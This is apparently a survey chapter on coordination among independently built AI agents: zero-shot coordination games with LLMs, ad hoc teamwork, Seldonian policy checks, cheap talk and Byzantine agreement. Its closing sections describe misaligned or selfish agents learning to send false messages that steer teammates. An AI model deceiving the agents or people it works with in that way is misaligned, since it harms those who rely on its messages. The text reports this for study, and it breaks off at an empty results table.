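The same paper introduced a game that shows why a message may not help agents built separately. Alice sees whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. The pair earn 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

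Two codes for the light work equally well, "on means cat" and "on means dog". The table gives the pair's total reward if Bob acts on what he sees.

| Alice's choice | Bob uses the same code | Bob uses the opposite code | Average between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Remove the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice thinks Bob shares her code with probability q, signalling is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. This is more than 5 only if q is above three-quarters.

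When Hu and colleagues paired ten agents trained by self-play, about half the pairs scored 10 points and the rest lost 10. Level 1 off-belief agents removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner. In these pairs, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random, so he learns nothing from it and declines to guess. Alice expects this, so she removes the wall for 5 points because signalling would earn only half a point.

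Using the light is explicit coordination, and the signal always arrives. But like the lanterns in the belfry, it works only if both partners share a code, so it can fail between strangers just as a habit of keeping left can. Removing the wall works because Bob can recognise a cat without a code. Coordination between strangers therefore depends less on whether they use messages or habits than on whether their actions rely on an arbitrary choice that both must share.

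### Two opposite codes that both seem natural

Language models might do better, since they can read the rules of the game and reason about a partner. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine small games, including Cat and Dog. They told the agents how the test worked and asked them for strategies that would succeed with independently built partners.

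In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini recognised that any code would be arbitrary, but to avoid paying 5, it decided that a light switched on would usually mean the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 never considered declining to guess. It reasoned that the "natural convention" was that on meant the dog, and it guessed wrong.

Some models did not use a code. Grok 4.1 Fast, as Alice, switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Telling agents that their partner was a copy of themselves made some of them perform worse. Without this information, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light for both animals.

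Hayler and colleagues also had five models write complete strategies as programs, without testing them. In Cat and Dog, the programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, 2.41 when the same model wrote the two programs separately, and −0.51 when different models wrote them. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English. In German the order is reversed, because "Hund" comes before "Katze".

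Newer or more capable models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time at high reasoning effort, which lets a model think longer before answering, and never at low effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time at any setting, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short text about coordination, with an instruction to avoid any action that relied on a signalling code or division of roles they could swap for an equivalent one. In the terms used here, the text is an agreed rule about when not to rely on a convention. Developers could adopt it without knowing which games their agents would face.

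The table shows the effect in three games when both players ran on the same model. "Ten rounds" is a repeated version of Cat and Dog, with coloured levers in place of the animals. In "Brittle Bridge", two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. A collapse deducts 1,000 points, and each turn deducts 1.

| Game and model | Score without principles | Score with principles | Failed without (%) | Failed with (%) |
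|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53 | 0 |
| Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten rounds, Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4 | 0 |
| Ten rounds, GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16 | 0 |
| Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14 | 30 |
| Brittle Bridge, GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10 | 10 |

The principles worked in single rounds of Cat and Dog, both between copies of a model and between different models. In all 16 pairings of four models from different companies, every game ended with a score of exactly 5. Without the principles, the pairings' average scores were between −1 and 7. Agents that were shown worked examples of good coordination in other games did not coordinate reliably.

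When the game lasted ten rounds, the same caution led to a much lower total. Players can use the first round to find out whether their codes match. If the codes don't match and only Bob then changes his reading, the pair lose 10 once and earn 10 nine times, for a total of 80. Agents with the principles accepted a smaller payoff to reveal the answer in every round and earned 50. Off-belief learning has the same weakness, because it ignores any code that partners develop as they play.

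On the bridge, Grok failed twice as often with the principles, but its failures were much less severe. A single collapse in the 50 runs would have pulled the average below −20, so an average of −15.86 means that the bridge never collapsed. Instead, the agents deadlocked, each waiting for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues point to a 2024 video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. They prefer excessive caution to reliance on arbitrary conventions. That is clearly right on the bridge, but stalled robotaxis can delay ambulances.

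The principles made less difference to agents that wrote programs, and raised scores between separately written programs mainly in Cat and Dog and one other game. An automatic search produced a shorter version of them, which advised agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations. The shorter version worked better than the original for Grok, but neither suits every game.

### Programs that agents test before they play

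In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much better results with stronger models. They gave each coding agent the rules of a game, tools for running code and up to two hours to write and improve a strategy. They told the agent to write a strategy that would do well with independently written partners, but the agent could test it only by having it play both roles. The finished program then played without the language model.

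These agents outperformed earlier methods on all six layouts of Overcooked V2, the simulated kitchen. When agents from separate runs were paired, the best of four earlier methods averaged between 6 and 112 points, depending on the layout, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218. On the two layouts that require players to form a convention during the game, the best earlier averages were 6 and 23, compared with 172 and 218 for Fable's programs.

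The agents also led on Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory. In a nine-card version in which players can forget what they have seen, agents trained with Other-Play scored 0. Programs that Fable wrote in separate runs averaged 6.9 when paired with each other, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a sample of 25 games. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair.

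This result depended on the agents' instructions as well as their capability. When Chirra and colleagues told the agents to maximise a program's score with itself, rather than to work with strangers, stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between that score and their score with other programs. The stronger models were better at inventing specialised conventions as well as at avoiding them. The chance to test and revise also mattered, and the program-writing agents in the earlier study did not have it.

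### Meeting a player with human conventions

The results in Hanabi were different. Chirra and colleagues paired each method with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: a set of bots trained on records of human games, and Will-Hanabi, a bot the game's community wrote to follow the H-group conventions that many human players use. The table gives average scores out of 25. A game scores 0 if the players lose all three lives.

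| Method | Own partner | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of Fable's program and self-play | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

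High-entropy training rewards agents for keeping their choices varied while they learn, which discourages arbitrary conventions. Agents trained this way in separate runs were almost perfectly compatible with each other, but scored only 4.41 with the bot Will-Hanabi. Fable's programs were weaker than these agents when paired with each other, but averaged 14.87 with Will-Hanabi. When the researchers gave Fable a description of the basic H-group conventions, its programs' score with the bot rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself.

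The hybrid method trains a neural network by self-play but also rewards it for choosing the same moves as Fable's program. It kept the high scores between separate runs and slightly exceeded Will-Hanabi's score with itself. Here a written description picked out the convention that the partner happened to use, which self-play could not be relied on to do, whether it ran for two days or two years.

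Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, help explain why agents trained without human conventions do so badly. They calculated how likely each played card was to be a mistake, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then subtracted the actual share of mistakes. A large gap suggests that players draw extra meaning from one another's actions, though a partner who simply hints at useful cards also produces one.

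The gap was 26 percentage points for people on a site where the H-group community plays. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. People and agents used many of the same conventions, but people also gave hints about one card to prompt a partner to play another. Agents at every level used such indirect hints far less. Greater skill among people does not explain the difference, since level 5 agents scored 24.16 on average and people scored 18.52. The community teaches its conventions to new players, but an agent that practises only with itself is not taught them.

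### Shared training as a shared convention

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same human text. This could give them a common convention that nobody designed, which might explain why agents built on them work together.

One of Hayler and colleagues' small games supports this idea. A player holding card 1 or card 2 has to signal which it is by choosing a lettered move. Two equally good codes are worth 10, and a safe option is worth 8. Programs written by five different models nearly all matched the letters to the numbers in order, and averaged 9.53 together. A method that ignores labels would have taken the safe 8. But the same habit lowered scores in a variant where only the reverse order could always earn 10. Some programs found the better code while others kept to alphabetical order, and the average between different models fell to 6.48.

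*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the choices of more than 20 models with those of people, also warns that models with different ideas of what stands out may fail when they work together, even if each is competent alone. Gemini's and GPT-5.2's opposite light codes are an example.

Chirra and colleagues checked whether their agents had simply remembered solutions. GPT-6 Astra named none of the six kitchen layouts correctly, but its programs still beat every earlier method. Both Claude models named all six, but no model could reconstruct a layout exactly. The agents also wrote compatible programs for two new layouts. On these, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 80 with their own partners but only 31 and 36 with agents from separate training runs.

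These checks make it unlikely that the agents were repeating memorised answers, but they may still have shared a sense of what a sensible partner would do, which would work just as well in a new kitchen. In Hanabi, prior knowledge almost certainly helped. The four models tested earned 83 to 89% of the available points for recalling the H-group conventions, and even without a description, Fable did far better with Will-Hanabi than agents that had never read human text. The models were worse at applying the conventions, answering only 42 to 75% of worked examples correctly.

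Conventions from shared training data are useful, but developers can't easily inspect them or count on them to last. Moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol changed how often the model removed the wall, without anyone having to decide that it should. It is safer to write down the conventions that matter, as the Hanabi community did.

### From other runs to real strangers

Most studies of zero-shot coordination test an agent with partners from other runs of the same program, which differ only in their random seed. Agents built independently would at least have different programmers. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play. They made 22 versions of the method by changing details such as network type, number of layers and learning rate, and trained eight agents with each. Half the versions played poorly even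 with their own partners, so the researchers left them out.

In Yokai, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Testing agents with partners from other runs of the same version was therefore a good substitute for testing them with partners from other versions, at least for one method in one game. But a single team chose all the variations, and separate companies might interpret a method's description in ways this team did not think of.

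Agents that coordinate well with other seeds of their own training method can still do badly with partners that follow a different method. In Hanabi, agents trained with high entropy lost almost no points when paired across seeds, but lost 20 points when paired with Will-Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues therefore call compatibility between runs necessary but not sufficient. Success with one kind of unfamiliar partner doesn't guarantee success with another either. Off-belief agents averaged 19.70 with the bots trained on human games and 5.19 with Will-Hanabi.

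The first tests of Other-Play with people revealed the same weakness. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but it averaged 9.15 with people and lost all three lives in 85% of those games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people and lost all three lives in 45% of games. Other-Play helped, but a developer who looked only at the scores between seeds would have expected the self-play agent to be a good partner for people too.

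### Reward and harm

All of these tests measure reward, and an average reward can hide how often things go badly wrong. Hayler and colleagues give the example of a pair that earns 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest, which has the same average as a pair that always earns 8. If a 0 stood for a crash, the first pair would be less safe. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that agents can work safely with people in the real world.

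The cost of a mistake also changes what a sensible stranger should do. If a wrong guess in Cat and Dog costs c instead of 10, signalling is better than removing the wall only when the chance that Bob shares the code is above

(5 + c)/(10 + c).

This is 75% for c = 10 and 99.5% for c = 1,000. At the higher value, even a code that almost everyone shares would not be reliable enough to replace a sure look at the animal, even though looking lowers the payoff.

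## Ad hoc teamwork with unknown teammates

In *ad hoc teamwork*, unlike in zero-shot coordination, an agent has to work with teammates whose builders may never have considered outsiders. For example, a warehouse might add a new robot to a fleet of older ones from three other manufacturers. The new robot's designer can't retrain the older robots or ask their makers to adopt a method such as Other-Play, so the new robot has to adapt.

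Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) list the usual assumptions in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the designer does not control the teammates, and everyone's goals at least partly overlap. A newcomer does not have to copy its teammates to adapt to them because, as Barrett, Agmon and colleagues (2014) point out in *Communicating with Unknown Teammates*, it may know something they don't.

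No fixed behaviour suits every teammate. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they grab different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that takes the first object with probability p succeeds with probability 1 − p with the first teammate and p with the second, so it can't guarantee a success rate above one half. But if the task repeats, the agent can tell after one round which teammate it has and succeed every time after that.

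### Will the other robot yield?

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse where some robots slow down to avoid crashes while others move fast and recklessly. A new robot can tell them apart by keeping a probability for each type of teammate and updating it with Bayes' rule after each action it observes.

Suppose another robot is coming down the aisle, and it either yields at crossings or does not. A robot that yields slows down at 90% of the crossings it approaches. One that does not yield slows down at 20%, perhaps because of a heavy load. The new robot starts with even odds and sees the other slow down once:

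P(yields) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

If the other robot slows down at the next crossing too, the same calculation starts from 0.82:

P(yields) = (0.82 × 0.9) / (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

The two robots then reach a crossing at the same time. The penalty is 10 for a crash and 1 for waiting, which is the safe fallback. There is no penalty for going first if the other robot yields.

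| What the new robot has seen | Chance that the other yields | Expected loss from going | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 5.0 | Wait |
| Slowed once | 0.82 | 1.8 | Wait |
| Slowed twice | 0.95 | 0.5 | Go |
| Slowed once, then kept its speed | 0.36 | 6.4 | Wait |

The robot should wait until it is more than 90% sure that the other will yield. If the penalty for a crash were 1,000, it would need to be 99.9% sure, which would take five slowdowns in a row.

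Waiting has drawbacks that are not shown in the table. The robot learns little about the other robot by waiting, because even a robot that yields will drive on when the crossing is clear. And if the other robot makes the same calculation, both may wait and end up in deadlock.

The update also considers only the types on the designer's list. Suppose a third type slows down to look as often as a yielding robot does but then goes anyway. Slowdowns can rule out the second type but not the third. If the starting probabilities are 45% for each of the first two types and 10% for the third, the chance that the other robot yields stays below 82% however often it slows down. The new robot should therefore keep waiting until it has seen what the other does when someone is in its way.

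### Training for the worst mix of partners

Designers who can't list the types by hand can train an agent with a varied pool of partners instead. They usually draw partners from the pool with equal probability, which favours a good average score and may neglect a few difficult partners. Villin and colleagues adapted a method called minimax-Bayes training, which prepares the agent for the worst distribution over partners. If U(π, β) is the average score of policy π with partners drawn from distribution β, training looks for the policy that maximises

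the minimum, over all distributions β, of U(π, β).

The agent learns to score better with the current mix of partners, while the mix shifts towards the partners the agent scores worst with. If training finds the best policy, that policy's average score with any other mix from the same pool will be at least as high as its average with the worst mix.

The mix could shift towards partners with whom no agent can score well. A second version of the method therefore uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible score with a partner and the agent's actual score. Regret is zero with these partners, so they drop out of the mix.

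Villin and colleagues first tested both versions on three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The players earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The training partners followed nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and the test partners were 512 random variations on them. The second test was a kitchen game in which two cooks deliver soup for 20 points a dish. Its ten training partners differed in how selfish and cautious they were, and a separate training run produced the test partners. The table gives scores with the test partners.

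| Training method | Dilemma, average | Dilemma, worst partner | Kitchen, average | Kitchen, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst mix by score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Worst mix by regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal mix | 8.07 | 2.48 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 117.4 | 6.7 |
| Random moves | 7.47 | 2.18 | 32.2 | 0.0 |

Preparing for the worst mix of teammates raised the lowest scores in both games. In the dilemma, the agent trained through self-play did worse than random moves because it had learned habits that suited only copies of itself.

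In the dilemma, however, the agent trained to raise its lowest score protected itself mainly by defecting. Its training mix had narrowed to a partner that always defects, so it never learned how to respond to one that cooperates. This kind of protection can make an agent a bad partner, since two players who always defect earn 3 each over three rounds, when they could have earned 12. With the test partners, the version trained on regret had a maximum regret of 4.35, compared with 9.00 for the score version.

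The guarantee also covers only the training pool. In the kitchen, the score version's result fell from 225 with its worst partner in the training pool to 66 with its worst partner in the test pool. Villin and colleagues proved that if a new partner's behaviour differs from a training partner's by less than ε, the agent's score changes by less than εT²r/2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward in one step. In the dilemma test this limit is 0.5 × 3² × 5/2 = 11.25 points, far more than the 3 points the agent was meant to protect. The proof therefore adds little to the experimental evidence that the agent does well with new partners.

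Part of the gain in the kitchen may come from faster learning. Training on the worst mix also beat training on an equal mix on the equally weighted average over all training partners, where the equal mix should do best. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mix worked like a curriculum.

ROTATE goes further by creating new teammates that expose the agent's weaknesses. Done the obvious way, this produces teammates that play well with one particular partner but sabotage the game whenever the agent acts differently from that partner. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues reward generated teammates for staying competent in every situation that comes up in training. ROTATE's agents outscored those from earlier methods with unseen teammates in Overcooked and a foraging game. But *JaxAHT* (2026), a larger benchmark that also covers Hanabi, found no algorithm that was consistently best.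 Agents that explicitly modelled their teammates did better mainly in tasks with distinct roles. The benchmark also showed that training from scratch tends to underestimate the best possible score with a given teammate. Villin and colleagues used training to estimate the best scores in the kitchen game, so the true regret there may be larger than they measured.

### Accepting a policy only on enough evidence

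Seldonian methods put the safeguard after training. The user states a requirement, such as a minimum rate of agreement between agents, and a confidence level. The requirement can also be a minimum reward, so that a new policy is acceptable only if it is unlikely to fall below a chosen standard. Zorzi and colleagues apply the idea to ad hoc teamwork in four steps:

1. Collect records of earlier runs with the teammates, along with a set of candidate policies and a list of possible teammate types.
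2. Use some of the records to estimate how the environment works and which type each teammate is.
3. Use the rest to estimate how well each candidate would meet the requirement. The records come from older policies, so the method gives more weight to runs in which the older policy acted as the candidate would.
4. Calculate a cautious lower limit for each estimate. Discard every candidate whose limit falls short, and return the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, return no policy.

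Suppose at least 90% of crossings must go smoothly. One candidate's success rate, estimated from the records, is 93%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. With 25 runs, the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 86%, so the method rejects the candidate. With 400 runs, the limit is just over 91%, so the method accepts it.

Zorzi and colleagues tested this on three games. In the first, three agents advance along a chain only if they all choose the same action, and the policy had to meet a minimum level of agreement. A method that picked the policy with the highest estimated reward chose one that broke this requirement in 10 to 25% of runs. The Seldonian method never did, and it returned a policy about a quarter of the time with only 20 recorded episodes. In a two-player version of blackjack, it needed about 5,000 episodes to start returning policies. With very few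 episodes, the less strict of its two statistical tests occasionally accepted a policy that broke the requirement. In a foraging game, it returned a policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 episodes.

None of these games included a measure of collisions, although the warehouse example is about avoiding them. The requirement also applies to an average, so a policy could pass while causing a rare serious crash. And the method assumes that teammates will behave as they did in the records, whatever the new policy does. If the older robots become bolder because the new one gives way more often, the stated confidence no longer holds.

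### When teammates want different things

Most work on ad hoc teamwork gives all the agents the same reward. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) instead studies agents whose goals overlap fully, partly or not at all. In one of its games, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a corner it values, but only if its partner goes there too. It can earn 0.2 points alone by going to the centre. It can't leave either place once it arrives, so a corner is the better choice only if its partner is more than 20% likely to come.

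GRILL learns how to pursue each goal separately from which goal to choose. The way to reach a corner is the same for everyone, so only the choice of corner depends on the partner. When the agents shared no goals, an agent trained by a standard method chose the right place less than 30% of the time, because it kept going to corners where nobody would join it. In a foraging game with three kinds of fruit, GRILL agents pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time at every level of goal overlap, though they still missed some chances to cooperate.

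Each agent also displayed a cue to its goals. When the cue was clear, training the agent to predict its teammate's actions raised its score in the foraging game by only 5.5%. The gain was 95% with a very noisy cue and 143% with none. Predicting actions therefore helps most when teammates don't reveal what they want. The cues were always honest, and an agent that wanted apples had no reason to stop another from collecting oranges, so the results don't extend to teammates that gain by misleading others.

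### Messages to strangers

If agents can talk, they don't have to learn everything by watching each other. Barrett and colleagues studied a task like carrying supplies after a disaster along routes of unknown quality, where only the newcomer knew which route was best. Each round it could report its last trip, report its average result on a route, or suggest a route, and each message had a cost. It considered two types of teammate, one that mostly chose the route with the best record and one that also favoured routes it had tried less. It simulated how each message would change their choices.

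With these two types of teammate, this planning beat both staying silent and always reporting the last trip. It also helped with teammates that students had written without considering outsiders, some of which didn't share what they knew. In that test, the researchers made the best route perform badly for the first five rounds, so that the newcomer had a false impression to correct. But planning can be slow. For seven teammates, ten rounds and two routes, the researchers' upper limit on the number of situations to consider is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, so in their experiments the newcomer simulated only a sample.

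Barrett and colleagues' teammates all understood the three kinds of message. Agents that learn their own signals have no such advantage with strangers, since their messages are lists of numbers with no meaning outside the group. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, tried to fix this by training agents to send messages close to what a language model would say in the same situation:

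training loss = task loss + λ × distance between the agent's message and the model's sentence.

To translate an agent's message, which is a list of numbers, a program finds the sentence in a stored collection whose numerical representation is closest to it. The researchers then teamed two trained agents with one LLM agent that was new to them. The table gives the average number of steps to finish three tasks, so lower is better.

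| Team | Chase, seeing nearby squares | Chase, seeing only own square | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-trained agents only | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| LLM agents only | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Language-trained agents and an LLM agent | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Agents with their own code and an LLM agent | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Silent agents and an LLM agent | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

Language-trained agents did better than agents that could not communicate in all three tasks. They beat agents using a private code by only about two steps in the chases, which could be due to chance with 24 episodes per team, and the private code did better in the rescue task. Teams that mixed language-trained and LLM agents also did worse than teams of either kind alone, so a shared language only partly overcame the difficulty of working with unfamiliar teammates.

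A readable message can also be wrong. In a test on locations missing from the agents' training, one message about prey at (1, 1) translated into a sentence that put the prey at (1, 0). A teammate would probably ignore a string of meaningless numbers but might act on that sentence.

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained to describe their observations in human language adapted better to new partners than agents that invented their own signals. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) compress messages into a small set of symbols, which saves bandwidth, and match the symbols to human concepts.

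### Good alone, worse together

LLM agents share a language from the start, but they can still misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. In the paired test, each agent received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, and could talk in any way they liked for up to 50 turns. To separate the difficulty of working together from that of combining two maps, the researchers also gave both maps to a single agent.

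Half the models solved the full maze almost perfectly alone, and about two-thirds did roughly as well with two partial maps. Nearly all did significantly worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The drop was largest for small models distilled from (trained to imitate) larger ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

Agents can use different conventions even when they are copies of the same model. In one failed conversation, two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other read the column first. The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order, so neither agent detected the mismatch.

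The agent that spoke first in effect set the convention for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's o3 usually began by defining a coordinate system, stating where the start was and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but proposed no system for naming positions. When the two worked together, they covered 77% of the route on average if o3 spoke first and 62% if GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style.

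Pairs of different models also disagreed more often than two copies of the same model did, but disagreement could be useful. Grok 3 mini kept its results high with weaker partners partly by challenging their mistakes and rechecking the map with them.

### When the team changes

A robot that has learned how its teammate behaves may later meet a replacement without knowing it. In the crossing example, two slowdowns made the new robot 95% sure that the other would yield. If there is a 20% chance that another robot has since taken over, and the new robot knows nothing about the replacement, its confidence should fall to

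0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

This is below the 90% the robot needs, so it should go back to waiting. It should do the same whenever the chance of replacement is above about 12%. A message that reliably identified the other robot would let the first robot keep what it had learned.

Davidson and colleagues replaced agents partway through a maze task. In one test, o3 talked with a weaker model for a few turns, and then a second copy of the weaker model took o3's place. Even when o3 had sent only its opening message, the weaker models did much better than without it. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the map, so it could not have given away the solution. In the reverse test, two weak models started and o3 then replaced one of them. The longer the weak models had talked before the switch, the less o3 could improve the result.

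The replacements could read the conversation so far, including the convention o3 had proposed before it left. Messages have this advantage over unspoken habits when membership changes. Bad conventions can persist in the same way, so it may be better to have the most capable agent start a task than to keep it in reserve.

An agent can also join a team without replacing anyone. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes robots tidying a simulated home and a newcomer that joins at step 50 to help them finish. When the teammates are LLM agents, they begin by telling one another what each can do, then negotiate who does what. The newcomer misses this exchange, so someone must repeat it or the newcomer must work out the division of labour by watching.

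## Agents that send false messages

A teammate with unfamiliar habits may be hard to understand but has no reason to mislead anyone, while a misaligned agent may have such a reason. Its false messages can arrive on time, in the right format and in clear English, so the channel that helps honest agents stay out of each other's way also lets a dishonest agent steer them.

### When to believe a stranger

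Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why such a message can still be believable. The speaker has no reason to lie if misleading the listener would hurt them both.

Suppose two cars reach a one-lane bridge together. If the first car's brakes are failing, it can't stop, so it radios the second car to wait. The second car would lose 3 by waiting because others are queuing behind it, while the first car, if its brakes work, would lose only 1.

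| First car's brakes | Second car waits | Second car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | First loses 0, second loses 3 | Both lose 10 |
| Working | First loses 0, second loses 3 | First loses 1, second loses 0 |

If one company owns both cars and counts both losses, the first car should report the state of its brakes truthfully. When its brakes work, the total loss is 1 if the second car goes first and 3 if the first car does. But a car that counts only its own losses does better when the other waits, whether or not its brakes work, so it gains by always reporting that they are failing.

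The second car should wait only if the chance of failing brakes is above 3 in 10. Suppose 1% of cars have failing brakes, and a share s of the others lie. The chance that a report is true is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99s),

which drops below 30% once s is above about 2.4%. One liar in 40 is therefore enough to make the warning not worth heeding, and the cars that ignore it will crash into the few whose brakes really have failed. If a crash cost 1,000 instead of 10, the second car should wait even if every car lied, and liars would always cross first.

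Agents' interests can also partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that messages can still be informative in this case, but only in broad categories. Suppose a car's urgency is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each car wants others to think its urgency is 0.1 higher than it is. If cars report exact figures, they will exaggerate. But a two-word code can work, with "low" for urgency below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. Other cars then infer an average urgency of 0.15 from "low" and 0.65 from "high". A car at 0.3 wants others to think its urgency is 0.4, which is midway between those averages, so cars below 0.3 do better with "low" and cars above it with "high". If cars wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even a two-word code would fail.

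Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. A program trained only to maximise its own reward may have no reluctance to lie.

### One traitor among three

In the two generals problem, both generals are honest and messages may get lost. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied the opposite case in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Every message arrives, but some generals are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, and a solution has to meet two conditions:

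1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he gave.

With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can defeat any method. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first can't tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who heard "retreat" has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

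Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows of. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice.

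Withstanding m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. If six generals could withstand two traitors, then three generals could each play the part of two and withstand one, which is impossible. Agreeing only roughly, for instance to attack within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard. The number of messages the method needs for a single order grows quickly, from 9 among four generals with one traitor to 156 among seven with two and 3,609 among ten with three.

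Digital signatures remove this limit, so loyal generals can follow the same order however many traitors there are. This requires that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed order without detection. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the two can compare orders, see that he signed both, and follow a rule set in advance, such as retreating. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport found that 2m + 1 members are enough to withstand m faulty ones if they can sign their messages. That is also the smallest group in which the honest members can outvote m liars.

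### What a signature proves

A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it, but not that the message is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, and that their methods ensure only that every processor uses the same value. For important inputs, they recommend several separate sensors. Encryption has the same limit, because an attacker who controls the sender can change a message before encrypting it.

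Signatures make it easier to punish a lie. At the bridge, a car with working brakes gains 1 by lying. If inspectors check one report in 50 and fine the sender of a false one 100, the average fine per lie is 2, which is more than the gain. This works only if the liar cares about the fine and is still around to pay it.

### A selfish agent learns to mislead

An agent can learn to lie without being programmed to. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams of agents that moved on a grid and exchanged learned messages. In one task, six agents explored an area and earned a reward for each new square. In another, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without any two occupying the same square. The researchers then replaced one agent with a selfish one and trained it to maximise its own reward while the others'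 behaviour stayed fixed. Finally, they retrained the team. The table gives average rewards.

| | Exploring: team | Exploring: selfish agent | Reaching goals: team | Reaching goals: selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
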